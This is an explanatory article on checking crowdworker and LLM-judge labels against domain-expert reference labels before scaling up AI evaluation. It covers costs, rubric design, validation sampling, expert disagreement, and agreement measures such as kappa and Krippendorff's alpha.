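# Checking crowdworkers and LLM judges against domain experts before using their labels to extend an evaluation

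## Why cheaper evaluators are checked against experts

Evaluating AI systems often requires judgments that only specialists can make well, such as whether a reply to a patient is safe or whether a therapy note leaves out something important. Specialists are slow and expensive, so a common approach is to have them label a small sample, have paid online workers or another language model label the same sample, and check how closely the cheaper labels match the specialists' before using the cheaper labelers for the rest.

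Suppose an AI system has answered 10,000 medical questions, and a team of physicians has time to label 200 of the answers as safe or harmful. Each answer is an item, and the evaluators draw the 200 at random to form the validation sample. Two physicians label each item without seeing the other's label, and they settle any disagreement by discussion or by asking a third physician. The evaluators then treat the final label, called the reference label, as correct. Physicians often disagree. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese adaptation of a benchmark of health consultations, pairs of physicians independently judged whether AI responses met 911 written criteria, and they gave the same verdict on 75.6%. This expert–expert agreement is the usual standard for judging a substitute for the experts.

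Next the cheaper evaluator labels the same 200 answers, blind to the reference labels. Suppose 20 of the 200 are harmful, and the evaluator catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 4 of the 180 safe ones. It matches the physicians on 192 answers, or 96%. The team can then accept all of its labels, accept them only for the kinds of answer where errors were rare, keep them but correct the totals for the known errors, or go back to the physicians. If the team accepts the labels, the cheaper evaluator alone labels the other 9,800 answers, the extension set, and no physician reads those. That makes the check on the 200 important, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many harmful answers the evaluator catches. The 80% figure rests on only 20 cases, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

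### Who the evaluators are and what they cost

A domain expert is someone with professional training in the field, such as a physician for medical answers or a licensed therapist for therapy notes. A crowdworker is a paid online worker whom evaluators recruit through a platform without requiring such training. An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluators prompt to label, score or compare outputs, usually those of other AI systems. The first two groups overlap somewhat. For example, the recruitment platform Prolific offers a general pool of more than 200,000 participants and, separately, "Domain Experts" whose skills in subjects such as healthcare or programming it has verified.

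The price of expert evaluation varies widely by task. In *TN-Eval* (2025), a project on the quality of behavioral therapy notes, one licensed therapist's evaluation of one note cost $190, and the total budget of $38,800 covered 50 conversations. At that rate, the 10,000 medical answers would cost $1.9 million to evaluate. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), clinicians in Rwanda cost $9.17 per answer, compared with about 12 cents for the most expensive LLM judge. Even $9.17 is too expensive for routine monitoring. Rwanda has roughly 60,000 community health workers. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* estimates that if each put one question to an AI system every working day, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of that price.

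The best figures on time come from *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians needed about ten minutes to evaluate one AI summary of a patient's records, while the LLM judge took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents. If medical answers took as long, 10,000 of them would occupy one physician for about 1,670 hours, most of a working year. The judge would finish in 61 hours, working one at a time, for $500. Crowdworkers fall between the two in cost, but not as close to the judge as their reputation suggests. Prolific requires pay of at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. At $12, a ten-minute evaluation costs $2 and the full set $20,000, before platform fees. Having several workers evaluate each answer multiplies that cost.

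Experts also get tired of the work. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot that advises teachers. The team asked teaching consultants to rate the chatbot's conversations, which meant reading each one in full, deciding which criteria applied, and giving a score with a reason. The consultants found this so tedious that the developers took over the rating, alongside an LLM judge that used criteria the consultants had helped to write.

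### What a label looks like

A yes-or-no label puts an item in one of two categories, such as safe or harmful. A rating places the item on a scale; the Rwandan clinicians scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. For a pairwise preference, the evaluator picks the better of two answers or calls a tie. Preferences pick up small differences that separate scores can miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 6 systems make 15 pairs per question and 18 make 153.

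A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an item. It leaves the evaluator a narrower question, because much of the expertise goes into writing the criteria beforehand. In HealthBench, the OpenAI benchmark that Hisada and colleagues adapted, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. A criterion might be that the answer tells the user to call an ambulance. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, the evaluator marks it met or not met, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

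Using a cheaper evaluator also moves the cost to the start. Hisada and colleagues paid physicians about 11,000 yen per case for a planned hour of adapting the rubric to Japan, reviewing it and grading one response. After that, a commercial LLM judge's verdict on a single criterion cost between $0.0008 and $0.006, or roughly one to eight cents for an answer with 13 criteria. Some evaluators now have a model write the rubric too. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) puts a clinician's rubric at $29.50 and a model's at $0.02. An evaluator who replaces experts in both writing rubrics and labeling responses has to check each substitution separately.

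### Three ways to extend coverage

Extending expert labels can mean covering more items of the same kind, new AI systems on the same items, or new fields and criteria.

The remaining 9,800 answers come from the same system as the 200, respond to the same stream of questions and fall under the same rubric. If the 200 were drawn at random, the error rates found on them apply to the rest, within sampling error and with few other assumptions. This can fail in practice because evaluators often have experts label a convenience sample, as Kim (2026) points out in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. Answers that were easy to collect may also be easy to judge.

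If a new model answers the same 10,000 questions, the rubric still applies, but the cheaper evaluator may make different mistakes on the new answers. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues tested LLM judges on French medical answers and found that the judgments depended on which source had generated the answer. Anyone using a judge on a new model's answers therefore has to assume both that the sample was fair and that the judge's errors do not change with the source. Validating the judge on last year's systems provides no direct evidence for the second assumption.

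A judge applied to new fields or criteria needs knowledge that the validation sample never tested. Croxford and colleagues' judge scored 0.818 for agreement with clinicians on record summaries (where 1 is perfect agreement) and 0.710 on a second task, summarizing a patient's diagnoses. Agreement can vary much more within a single subject. Kim cites work on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLM judges, after allowing for chance, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects.

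The correct answer sometimes changes from one country to another. One of Hisada and colleagues' cases, about acute chest pain, came from Brazil. The same judge graded 54 AI responses to it under two versions of the rubric. None met the criterion on calling for help under a machine translation into Japanese that kept the Brazilian emergency numbers, but 48 met it under the version that physicians had approved for Japan, where the number is 119. In such cases the old reference labels are no use, and experts have to decide again what counts as correct.

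### Verdicts and estimates

How accurate a cheap label has to be depends on whether it is used to estimate a rate or to judge individual answers. If the earlier example is scaled up to all 10,000 answers, 1,000 of them are harmful. The cheaper evaluator catches 800 of these, misses 200 and wrongly flags 200 safe answers. It flags 1,000 answers in total, so an evaluator who wants to publish the rate gets the correct figure of 10%, because the errors cancel. But if a hospital used the same labels to hold back harmful answers, 200 harmful answers would reach patients, and one in five of the answers it held back would be safe.

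Real data also show that average scores and rankings can stay stable while individual verdicts change. Hisada and colleagues graded 18 models under both the translated and the adapted rubric. The average score moved by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Yet on identical responses, 17.7% of the verdicts on reworded criteria flipped, compared with 7.3% when the judge regraded unchanged criteria.

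Averaging scores does not always cancel a judge's errors. All nine judge configurations in that study scored cases lower than the physicians did, by between 0.05 and 0.22, so averaging thousands of their scores gives a precise number that is too low. The ranking of systems can still be correct if the judge lowers every system's score by the same amount, but that also needs to be checked.

### Reliability and validity

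An evaluator is reliable if it gives the same answer when repeated, and valid if it measures the right thing. LLM judges tend to be very reliable. Williams and colleagues ran five of them three times each on the same responses and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Each judge agreed with itself at 0.90 on average, but agreement between judges and clinicians was 0.22.

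For example, one rubric criterion asked whether a response had potential for demographic bias. Local clinicians saw such potential in some of the roughly 3,000 responses, but the judges gave virtually all of the responses a perfect score. A judge that always gives full marks is perfectly repeatable but worthless on that criterion. Running it again, or adding similar judges that agree with it, would make the result look more reliable without making it more accurate.

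The clinicians agreed among themselves at just 0.32, so they are an imperfect standard too. Still, comparison with experts is usually the most direct evidence of validity that evaluators have, because it brings in knowledge from outside the judge. This evidence is not conclusive, and Kim stresses that a judge can agree closely with experts without rating the same quality. For example, if the better answers in a validation sample are also longer, a judge that rewards length will agree with the physicians on that sample but disagree with them when an answer is long, confident, and wrong.

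### From crowdsourcing to LLM judges

Researchers began using crowdworkers in place of experts on a large scale around 2008. For *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues bought 21,690 labels for $25.82 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. The tasks included rating the emotion in news headlines and deciding which of two events came first. On the headlines, the average rating from four workers tracked the experts' ratings about as well as a single expert's did, though even ten workers fell short when rating fear. On one item in another task, workers voted nine to one against an expert label that was wrong.

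People who retell this study often leave out two details. Snow and colleagues chose tasks they expected non-experts to find natural, and judging a drug dose is not such a task. The prices are also out of date. The study paid two cents for thirty word-similarity ratings, and two cents now buys nine seconds of work at Prolific's minimum rate. Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* page.

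LLM judges became popular in 2023. The figure people still quote for them, over 80% agreement with humans, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions covering writing, roleplay, math, coding and similar general uses. Six chatbots answered them, and GPT-4 and 58 people compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the people themselves.

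Those percentages leave out ties. When ties are included, along with cases where GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers, the figures for the first turn are 66% and 63%. Agreement also ranged from about 70% when two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. The 58 "experts" were mostly graduate students, and the paper, by its own account, "largely neglects safety". GPT-4 did badly when a judgment depended on correctness. On ten math questions, each shown in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Models have since become much better at mathematics, so that last figure is out of date. The 85% is also out of date because it describes a 2023 model judging general chat.

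MT-Bench nevertheless became a precedent for using LLM judges on many other tasks. Croxford and colleagues cite it as one, but they also ran their own comparison with clinicians, arguing that medical summaries are unusually sensitive to invented and missing facts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the medical studies, likewise presents LLM judges as promising for scaling up evaluation, not for replacing clinicians' review. According to Kim, common practice is looser. Evaluators collect expert ratings on whatever items are handy, usually without justifying how many, and check that the LLM's agreement with the experts clears some threshold. They then discard the expert ratings and rely on the LLM's alone.

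## Making the expert reference labels

A check against experts is only as reliable as the experts' labels. If the physicians in the opening example had misread the criterion, or labeled only the easy answers, the cheaper evaluator's 96% agreement with them would be weak evidence that its labels were accurate.

In *Thomson*, a report on language models that Thomson Reuters built for legal, tax and news work, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed procedure for making such labels. The experts work from a screened guideline, practice on a shared batch, label the full sample independently, and then discuss only the items they disagree on. Chen and colleagues say this works in practice and offer it as a template for any field. They don't give agreement figures with and without the steps, so the case for each one rests mostly on common sense and experience.

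### Deciding what the label means

Evaluators first have to decide exactly what the experts will judge. A "harmful" medical answer could be one that contains any error, would injure a typical patient who followed it, or would injure the particular patient who asked. Physicians with the same medical opinion could label an answer differently because they interpret "harmful" differently.

It often helps to split a broad quality into parts. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied how 14 language models reply when a user disputes their answer. They used separate labels for whether the model kept its claim and whether it apologized. A third of the replies contained an apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim, so a single label for "gave in" would have mixed two behaviors. The separate labels also showed that two expert annotators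 agreed more about apologies (kappa 0.91) than about what happened to the claim (kappa 0.54).

When the items are long written answers, experts can write a model answer to serve as the reference. Chen and colleagues divide their model answers into information that an answer must contain and information that strengthens it, and they count an omission against an answer only when the missing information is required.

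Domain experts aren't necessarily good at writing definitions like these. The teaching consultants in the study by Szymanski and colleagues struggled to design evaluation criteria, partly because they knew little about AI.

### Choosing the experts

Chen and colleagues advise matching experts to the task by sub-specialty. A good cardiologist may not be competent to judge an answer about cancer treatment, nor a tax lawyer one about securities. They warn that a poor match at best requires extra training and at worst causes disagreements that discussion can't settle.

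This is sensible advice, but the best available data don't clearly support it. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments in which 186 physicians decided whether an AI response met a criterion. Physicians judging within their own specialty disagreed with colleagues about as often as those judging outside it. However, Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded, so they could easily have missed a real effect. In addition, about 41% of the questions fell under family or internal medicine, where narrow training probably matters less.

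Many evaluators use few experts or none. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges. Thirteen involved no human experts, 21 used one to four, ten used five to 19, and five used 20 or more. The median among the 36 studies that used experts was three. These experts ranged from graduate students to specialists with decades of experience, and six studies didn't give their experts' credentials.

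The experts' role also varied between studies. In some, they produced reference labels or answers, which Li and colleagues consider the strongest form of validation. In others, they scored the same outputs as the judge or reviewed a sample of the judge's verdicts. Reviewing verdicts is especially weak validation because an expert who has seen a verdict may just agree with it.

Li and colleagues propose MedJUDGE, a framework that ties the size of the expert panel to the risk. Under it, experts from one site are enough for research uses. Uses that affect patients indirectly need specialists from several sites, and uses that inform care directly need several institutions and a replication. Nobody has yet shown that panels of this kind catch more errors.

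Standards for checking judges can vary within one project. Chen and colleagues compared their legal LLM judge with four experts who each had at least ten years of experience. For their safety tests, they had a language model grade 11,167 responses from each system. They acknowledge that they never checked those grades against human judgments.

### Writing the guideline and practicing on it

The experts follow a set of instructions called the guideline. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of guidelines from major language-processing venues that found at least one of eight kinds of flaw in 77% of them. These flaws included ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales, missing instructions for edge cases, and unwarranted assumptions about what annotators already know.

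In their remedy, a language model drafts the guideline, a person revises it against the list of flaws, and a model then searches the revision for any that remain. A person does the revising because ethical oversights and unconscious bias are hard to leave to a model. All this happens before any expert sees the guideline, so experts don't spend expensive time finding obvious gaps.

Next, the experts do a calibration round, in which they independently label a small shared batch, compare their answers, and revise the guideline where they understood it differently. Chen and colleagues call skipping this round the most common cause of low agreement. They choose varied and awkward cases for the batch. For medical answers, an awkward case might be a reply that gives the right dose but omits a warning for people with kidney disease.

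Evaluators should keep this batch out of the validation sample because its labels come from group discussion and it contains far more hard cases than the material the crowdworkers or LLM judges will label.

### Drawing the validation sample

The simplest sound way to choose items for the experts to label is to list every item and pick at random. A convenience sample can overstate a judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge matches physicians on 95% of simple answers and 75% of complicated ones, and the full set contains equal numbers of each. The judge's agreement with physicians across the full set is then 85%. If only a tenth of the answers in a convenience sample are complicated, the measured agreement will be 93%.

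Gaps of this size are realistic. Li and colleagues report agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation tasks and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning.

A random sample may still contain too few items of an important kind. If emergencies make up 5% of the questions, a random sample of 200 will include about ten. Evaluators can instead stratify the sample by dividing the items into groups, such as medical fields, and drawing a set number at random from each. Alnasser and colleagues did this for 320 of their 32,340 responses, balancing the sample across models, tasks, subjects and types of challenge. Stratifying this way still doesn't guarantee enough examples of a rare outcome. Models completely replaced their original claim in only 1.5% of responses, so a sample of 320 would contain about five.

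Stratifying by difficulty is harder because evaluators can't easily tell in advance which items are difficult. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to use features such as response length and the wording of the criterion to predict which cases physicians would disagree on. Their model ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Evaluators can use rough markers of difficulty, such as missing patient details, but they shouldn't expect to find most of the hard items this way.

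Another way to find more of the rare cases is to sample separately from the answers the cheaper evaluator flagged and those it didn't. In the earlier example, it flagged 1,000 of the 10,000 answers, 800 of them correctly, and missed 200 harmful ones among the other 9,000. If physicians label 100 random answers from each group, they should find about 80 harmful ones in the first and two in the second, compared with about 20 in a random sample of 200 from all the answers.

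In the raw counts, the evaluator now appears to have caught 80 of 82 harmful answers, or 98%, when the true figure is 80%. The correction is to weight each label by the number of answers it represents, which is ten in the flagged group and 90 in the other. The estimate becomes 800 caught and 180 missed, or 82%. But it depends heavily on the two missed cases. If the physicians had found only one, the estimate would be 90%, and if they had found three, it would be 75%. Sampling flagged answers at a higher rate is therefore good for studying false alarms but much less useful for finding out what the evaluator misses.

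### Labeling, settling disputes and keeping the record

Each expert should label alone, without seeing the other experts' labels, the cheaper evaluator's verdict or, where possible, which system wrote the answer. Agreement between experts has to be measured on these first labels, because after discussion the experts will agree on nearly everything, and that agreement is weak evidence that the task was clear.

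Chen and colleagues send only the disputed items back for discussion. If two experts still can't agree, a neutral expert chosen in advance decides, so that the label doesn't go to whoever argues longest. Chen and colleagues prefer this to a majority vote. Discussing only the disputed items saves time, but it misses items on which both experts made the same mistake. Where possible, evaluators should probably have someone review a few of the agreed items too.

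A second expert can label just a sample of the responses. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, one expert labeled all 320 responses and a second labeled 100 of them blind. This was enough to measure how closely the two agreed, though most of the reference labels still reflect one person's judgment.

The experts' individual labels are worth keeping after the final label is settled, because they show whether a judge that disagrees with the final label made a plain mistake or sided with a minority of experts. The final label can also depend on who is on the panel. If two equally qualified panels would agree on 70% of yes-or-no items, and a judge matches the first panel on 70%, it could match the second on anything from 40% to 100%, depending on how often the judge and the second panel differ from the first on the same items.

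### Separating tuning from testing

Evaluators usually try several prompts before settling on a judge. If they choose the prompt that produces labels closest to the experts' and report that agreement as the judge's accuracy, the figure will be too high.

For example, if 20 prompts would each agree with the experts 80% of the time in the long run, chance alone would move each prompt's score on 100 items by about four percentage points. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would typically score about 87%, then fall back to 80% on new items. Real prompts make overlapping errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

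Evaluators should split the expert-labeled items into two parts before any tuning starts. They use one part to write the prompt, choose the model and supply worked examples, and they use the other only once, at the end. Items that share a question should go in the same part.

Chen and colleagues recommend using patterns of expert disagreement to revise the judge's criteria. This is a good way to improve a judge, but it is also tuning, so the revised judge needs to be tested on items that weren't used in the revision.

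### What expert–expert agreement can show

Agreement between experts is the usual standard because it makes little sense to require a judge to match physicians 95% of the time if physicians match each other 75% of the time. When experts agree less often than that, their disagreement also suggests that the reference labels are unreliable, and meeting such a low standard is weak evidence that the judge is good.

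A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without being better than they are. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to compare reports that an AI pipeline had written about research ideas proposed by their system. To check this judge, they recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Five people judged each of ten pairs of reports. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, while the judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

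With only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's figure is wide, running from 54% to 80%, and it includes 58%. Even a precise 68% would not show that the judge has better judgment than the experts. Suppose experts split 70 to 30 on every pair. Two experts picked at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while an evaluator that always picks the majority's choice will agree with a random expert 70% of the time. The evaluator scores higher because it never picks the minority's choice, whether or not the majority is right. An expert who correctly saw a flaw that most others missed would score lower.

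Artiles and colleagues conclude only that the judge follows expert consensus more closely than a typical individual does, which is fair. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret a similar medical result the same way, attributing it to the models' consistency. In that result, a panel of LLM judges had slightly higher agreement (0.47) than clinicians had with one another (0.43).

A judge can also make serious errors while matching the experts' level of agreement. When labelling what happened to the disputed claim, Alnasser and colleagues' judge had a kappa of 0.52 with the first expert, almost the same as the 0.54 between the two experts. But on the responses where both experts chose the same category, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. Alnasser and colleagues took the similar kappas as a sign that the four categories were hard for everyone, but if that were the whole problem, the judge should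 have done well on the responses where the experts agreed. Evaluators should always check separately how often the judge matches the experts on those responses.

### Why experts disagree

Low agreement can come from carelessness, a vague rubric, missing information or a real difference of professional opinion. Each needs a different response, so it helps to identify the cause.

Giving an expert the same item again some weeks later directly tests for carelessness and inconsistency. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline diagnosis, and matched their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement between its physicians comes from carelessness or inconsistency. A few bad graders don't seem to be the cause, since removing the votes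 of seven outlying physicians changed the 22.5% disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

When experts agree on the main point but split over fine distinctions, it is a sign that the rubric is vague. Alnasser and colleagues' experts often disagreed about how far a model had revised its claim. Merging the four categories into two, roughly "kept" and "dropped", raised the experts' kappa from 0.54 to 0.67. Rewriting the rubric won't always help this much. In HealthBench, differences between criteria accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

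Missing information had a clearer effect on disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The rate was only 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain. Physicians may find it easy to agree that a response should admit uncertainty when the evidence is unsettled. Criteria about expressing uncertainty did have the lowest disagreement of HealthBench's seven groups.

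This suggests that adding patient details would reduce disagreement, though Borgohain and Mariathas didn't test this. But the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation. Most disagreement was specific to particular combinations of response, criterion and physician, and none of their measures could predict it.

When experts discuss a disputed item, evaluators should ask why they disagree. If an expert made a slip, the label needs correcting. A vague criterion needs to be rewritten, and every item it affects needs new labels. If information is missing, evaluators can add it or allow "cannot tell" as an answer. If experts understand the criterion in the same way, have the same facts and still disagree, evaluators should record the disagreement.

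### When more than one label is defensible

A single expert may also think two labels are reasonable for the same item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most evaluations still make people pick one label, which hides the indeterminacy and can lead evaluators to choose the wrong judge.

Suppose raters must say whether a comment is toxic. Let *t* be the share who accept only "yes", *b* the share who find both answers reasonable, and *f* the chance that one of the raters who find both reasonable picks "yes" when forced to choose. The share of "yes" labels is then *t* + *fb*. If *t* is 40%, *b* is 30% and *f* is one half, 55% of the labels are "yes". If a judge has the same *t* and *b* but always picks "no" when both answers seem reasonable, only 40% of its labels are "yes". The majority label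 is then "yes" for the people and "no" for the judge, although they differ only in how they choose between two reasonable answers.

We can't determine this from the forced labels, because many combinations of *t*, *b* and *f* produce the same 55%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the underlying views are recoverable only if the instructions specify what to do when several answers seem right. One fix is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it in those cases. Another is to let raters mark every label they consider reasonable. Whoever uses the labels can then decide how to treat the unclear items. For instance, a hospital might hold back any answer that could reasonably count as harmful.

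Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that the usual method could select a judge that performed up to 30% worse than the one their method chose. On the toxicity task, the best judge ranked second to last under forced choice. Rating toxicity doesn't require specialist knowledge and the models are now old, so we don't know how large the effect would be with physicians and current judges. The mathematical problem remains whenever experts have to pick one label but would accept more than one.

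### When the experts are wrong

Some people object to the whole approach because experts are biased and make mistakes. Experts do make mistakes. In one study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance, and 48% on borderline cases. Experts from the same hospital or school may also share a false belief, in which case they could agree closely and still be wrong.

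Experts who settle disagreements by discussion catch one another's slips and gaps in knowledge, but not errors they all share. Drawing experts from several institutions should make shared errors less likely.

Outcome data can sometimes settle the matter independently, as when a later test confirms a diagnosis or a court rules on a disputed clause. But most AI answers have no recorded outcome, and bad advice often happens to do no harm.

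Objective checks are available more often. Evaluators can compare a drug dose with an official reference, look up whether a cited court case exists, or confirm that an answer gives the right emergency number. They can also check an answer against a dated clinical guideline, though someone still has to decide whether the guideline fits the patient. These checks cover only parts of most answers, so experts are still needed for the rest. But evaluators should use objective checks wherever they can, because the resulting labels don't depend on the experts or the judge, and evaluators can use them to find out which is right when the two disagree.

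## Measuring agreement and error

Once experts and either crowdworkers or an LLM judge have labeled the same sample, evaluators need more than one number to summarize how well the labels match. For example, an LLM judge can agree with physicians on almost 94% of answers and still be wrong about more than a third of the answers it flags.

### One judge and four counts

Of the 10,000 medical answers, 1,000 are harmful. Suppose an LLM judge still catches 800 of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 450 safe answers instead of 200.

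| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

In practice, evaluators have to estimate these counts from the validation sample. Four measures follow directly from them:

- Percent agreement = (harmful flagged + safe passed) ÷ all answers = 9,350 ÷ 10,000 = 93.5%
- Sensitivity = harmful flagged ÷ all harmful = 800 ÷ 1,000 = 0.80
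- Specificity = safe passed ÷ all safe = 8,550 ÷ 9,000 = 0.95
- Precision = harmful flagged ÷ all flagged = 800 ÷ 1,250 = 0.64

Percent agreement is the traditional measure, as McHugh (2012) notes in *Interrater reliability*. However, an evaluator can score well on it without even reading the answers. Here, an evaluator that never flags an answer agrees with the physicians 90% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the judge.

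Sensitivity and specificity would reveal that evaluator's failure, because its sensitivity is zero. Both measures are needed, since a judge that flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a judge that flags nothing has a specificity of 1. Both are also calculated as if the reference labels were correct. Suppose a judge is perfect but the physicians mistakenly label 2% of the safe answers as harmful. The physicians then label 1,180 answers as harmful, while the judge flags the 1,000 that actually are, so its measured sensitivity is about 85%.

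### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two evaluators would reach by chance if each kept their own label frequencies:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The physicians label 10% of the answers harmful and the judge labels 12.5% harmful. If the two sets of labels were independent, they would agree on "harmful" for 0.10 × 0.125 = 1.25% of answers and on "safe" for 0.90 × 0.875 = 78.75%. Chance agreement is therefore 80%, and kappa is (0.935 − 0.80) ÷ 0.20 = 0.675. For the evaluator that never flags anything, chance agreement is 90%, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

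Kappa doesn't show which errors an evaluator makes. A second judge that never raised a false alarm but missed 464 of the 1,000 harmful answers would also have a kappa of 0.675. A hospital that wanted to stop harmful answers would much prefer the first judge, which misses 200.

### What happens when harmful answers are rarer

Kappa and precision both depend on prevalence, the true share of harmful answers. The table shows the same judge, with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.95, on three sets of answers.

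| Prevalence | Share flagged | Percent agreement | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.5% | 87.5% | 0.75 | 94% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 93.5% | 0.675 | 64% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 94.7% | 0.36 | 25% |

At 2% prevalence, 200 of the 10,000 answers are harmful, and the judge catches 160 of them. It also wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 safe answers (5%). Only about a quarter of its flags are correct, although its percent agreement is the highest of the three.

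This is a practical problem when evaluators deliberately fill a validation sample with harmful answers to get enough of them. If half of the sample is harmful, they will measure a kappa of 0.75 and a precision of 94%, and neither figure will apply to an extension set where harm is rare. They can work out the new precision from the prevalence *π*:

precision = *π* × sensitivity ÷ [*π* × sensitivity + (1 − *π*) × (1 − specificity)]

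This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which is plausible only if the harmful answers in the new set are about as easy to spot as those in the original set.

Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. In an example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners gave yes-or-no ratings to 60 eyes and agreed on 53 (88%). They both said yes for 52 eyes and no for one, and kappa was 0.18. In the article's rearranged version, 27 of the agreements are yes and 26 are no, which raises kappa to 0.77 without changing percent agreement.

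The low kappa in the original data seems reasonable. The examiners agreed on "no" for only one eye and disagreed on seven, so the data contain almost no evidence that they could recognize a "no" in the same way.

Some researchers switch to measures that are less sensitive to prevalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of judges for legal document retrieval, prefers Gwet's AC2 to Krippendorff's alpha when ratings are skewed. The ophthalmology article discusses prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which for yes-or-no labels is 2*p*ₒ − 1. These measures avoid the paradox, but they can give high scores to an evaluator that finds nothing. In the 10% example, the evaluator that never flags anything gets an adjusted kappa of 0.80 and, on the yes-or-no version of Gwet's coefficient, 0.89. This makes them worse than ordinary kappa when the purpose is to find rare harmful answers.

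### Ratings and larger panels

Ordinary kappa counts a rating of 4 against an expert's 5 as just as wrong as a rating of 1. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

κ_w = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Linear weights measure a disagreement by the number of steps between the two ratings. Quadratic weights use the square of that number, so a three-step difference counts nine times as much as a one-step difference.

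The choice of weights can change kappa considerably. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) uses data from two neurologists who sorted 149 patient records into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. They agreed exactly on 64 records, were one class apart on another 64, and were further apart on 21. Kappa for these data is 0.21 without weights, 0.38 with linear weights and 0.52 with quadratic weights. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret if the study doesn't name the weights.

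The neurologist from Winnipeg was much more willing to make the diagnosis, putting 84 patients in the "certain" class while the one from New Orleans put 44 there. None of the three values shows this difference. Evaluators can easily find this kind of difference in an LLM judge by comparing how often it and the experts use each rating.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of evaluators, even if some haven't labeled every item:

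α = 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. For yes-or-no labels, a disagreement counts as 1 and an agreement as 0. The example judge disagrees with the physicians on 6.5% of answers. Of their pooled labels, 11.25% are "harmful", so two random labels disagree 2 × 0.1125 × 0.8875 = 20.0% of the time, and alpha is about 0.67.

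That is almost the same as kappa, but the two measures differ more when evaluators use labels at different rates. Alpha calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, so such differences lower it. The evaluator that never flags anything has a kappa of 0 and an alpha of −0.05.

A single alpha for a mixed panel can hide a bad judge. Four physicians and one LLM judge form ten pairs of raters, six of which don't include the judge. If the physicians agree well with each other, alpha can look respectable even when the judge often disagrees with them. Researchers should calculate alpha for the physicians alone and compare the judge with them separately.

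### Correlation

Correlation shows whether two evaluators put items in a similar order. The most common measure for ranks is Spearman's correlation. If *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and there are *n* items without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Kendall's tau instead looks at every pair of items and counts how many the two evaluators put in the same order (*C*) and in opposite orders (*D*):

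τ = (*C* − *D*) ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2]

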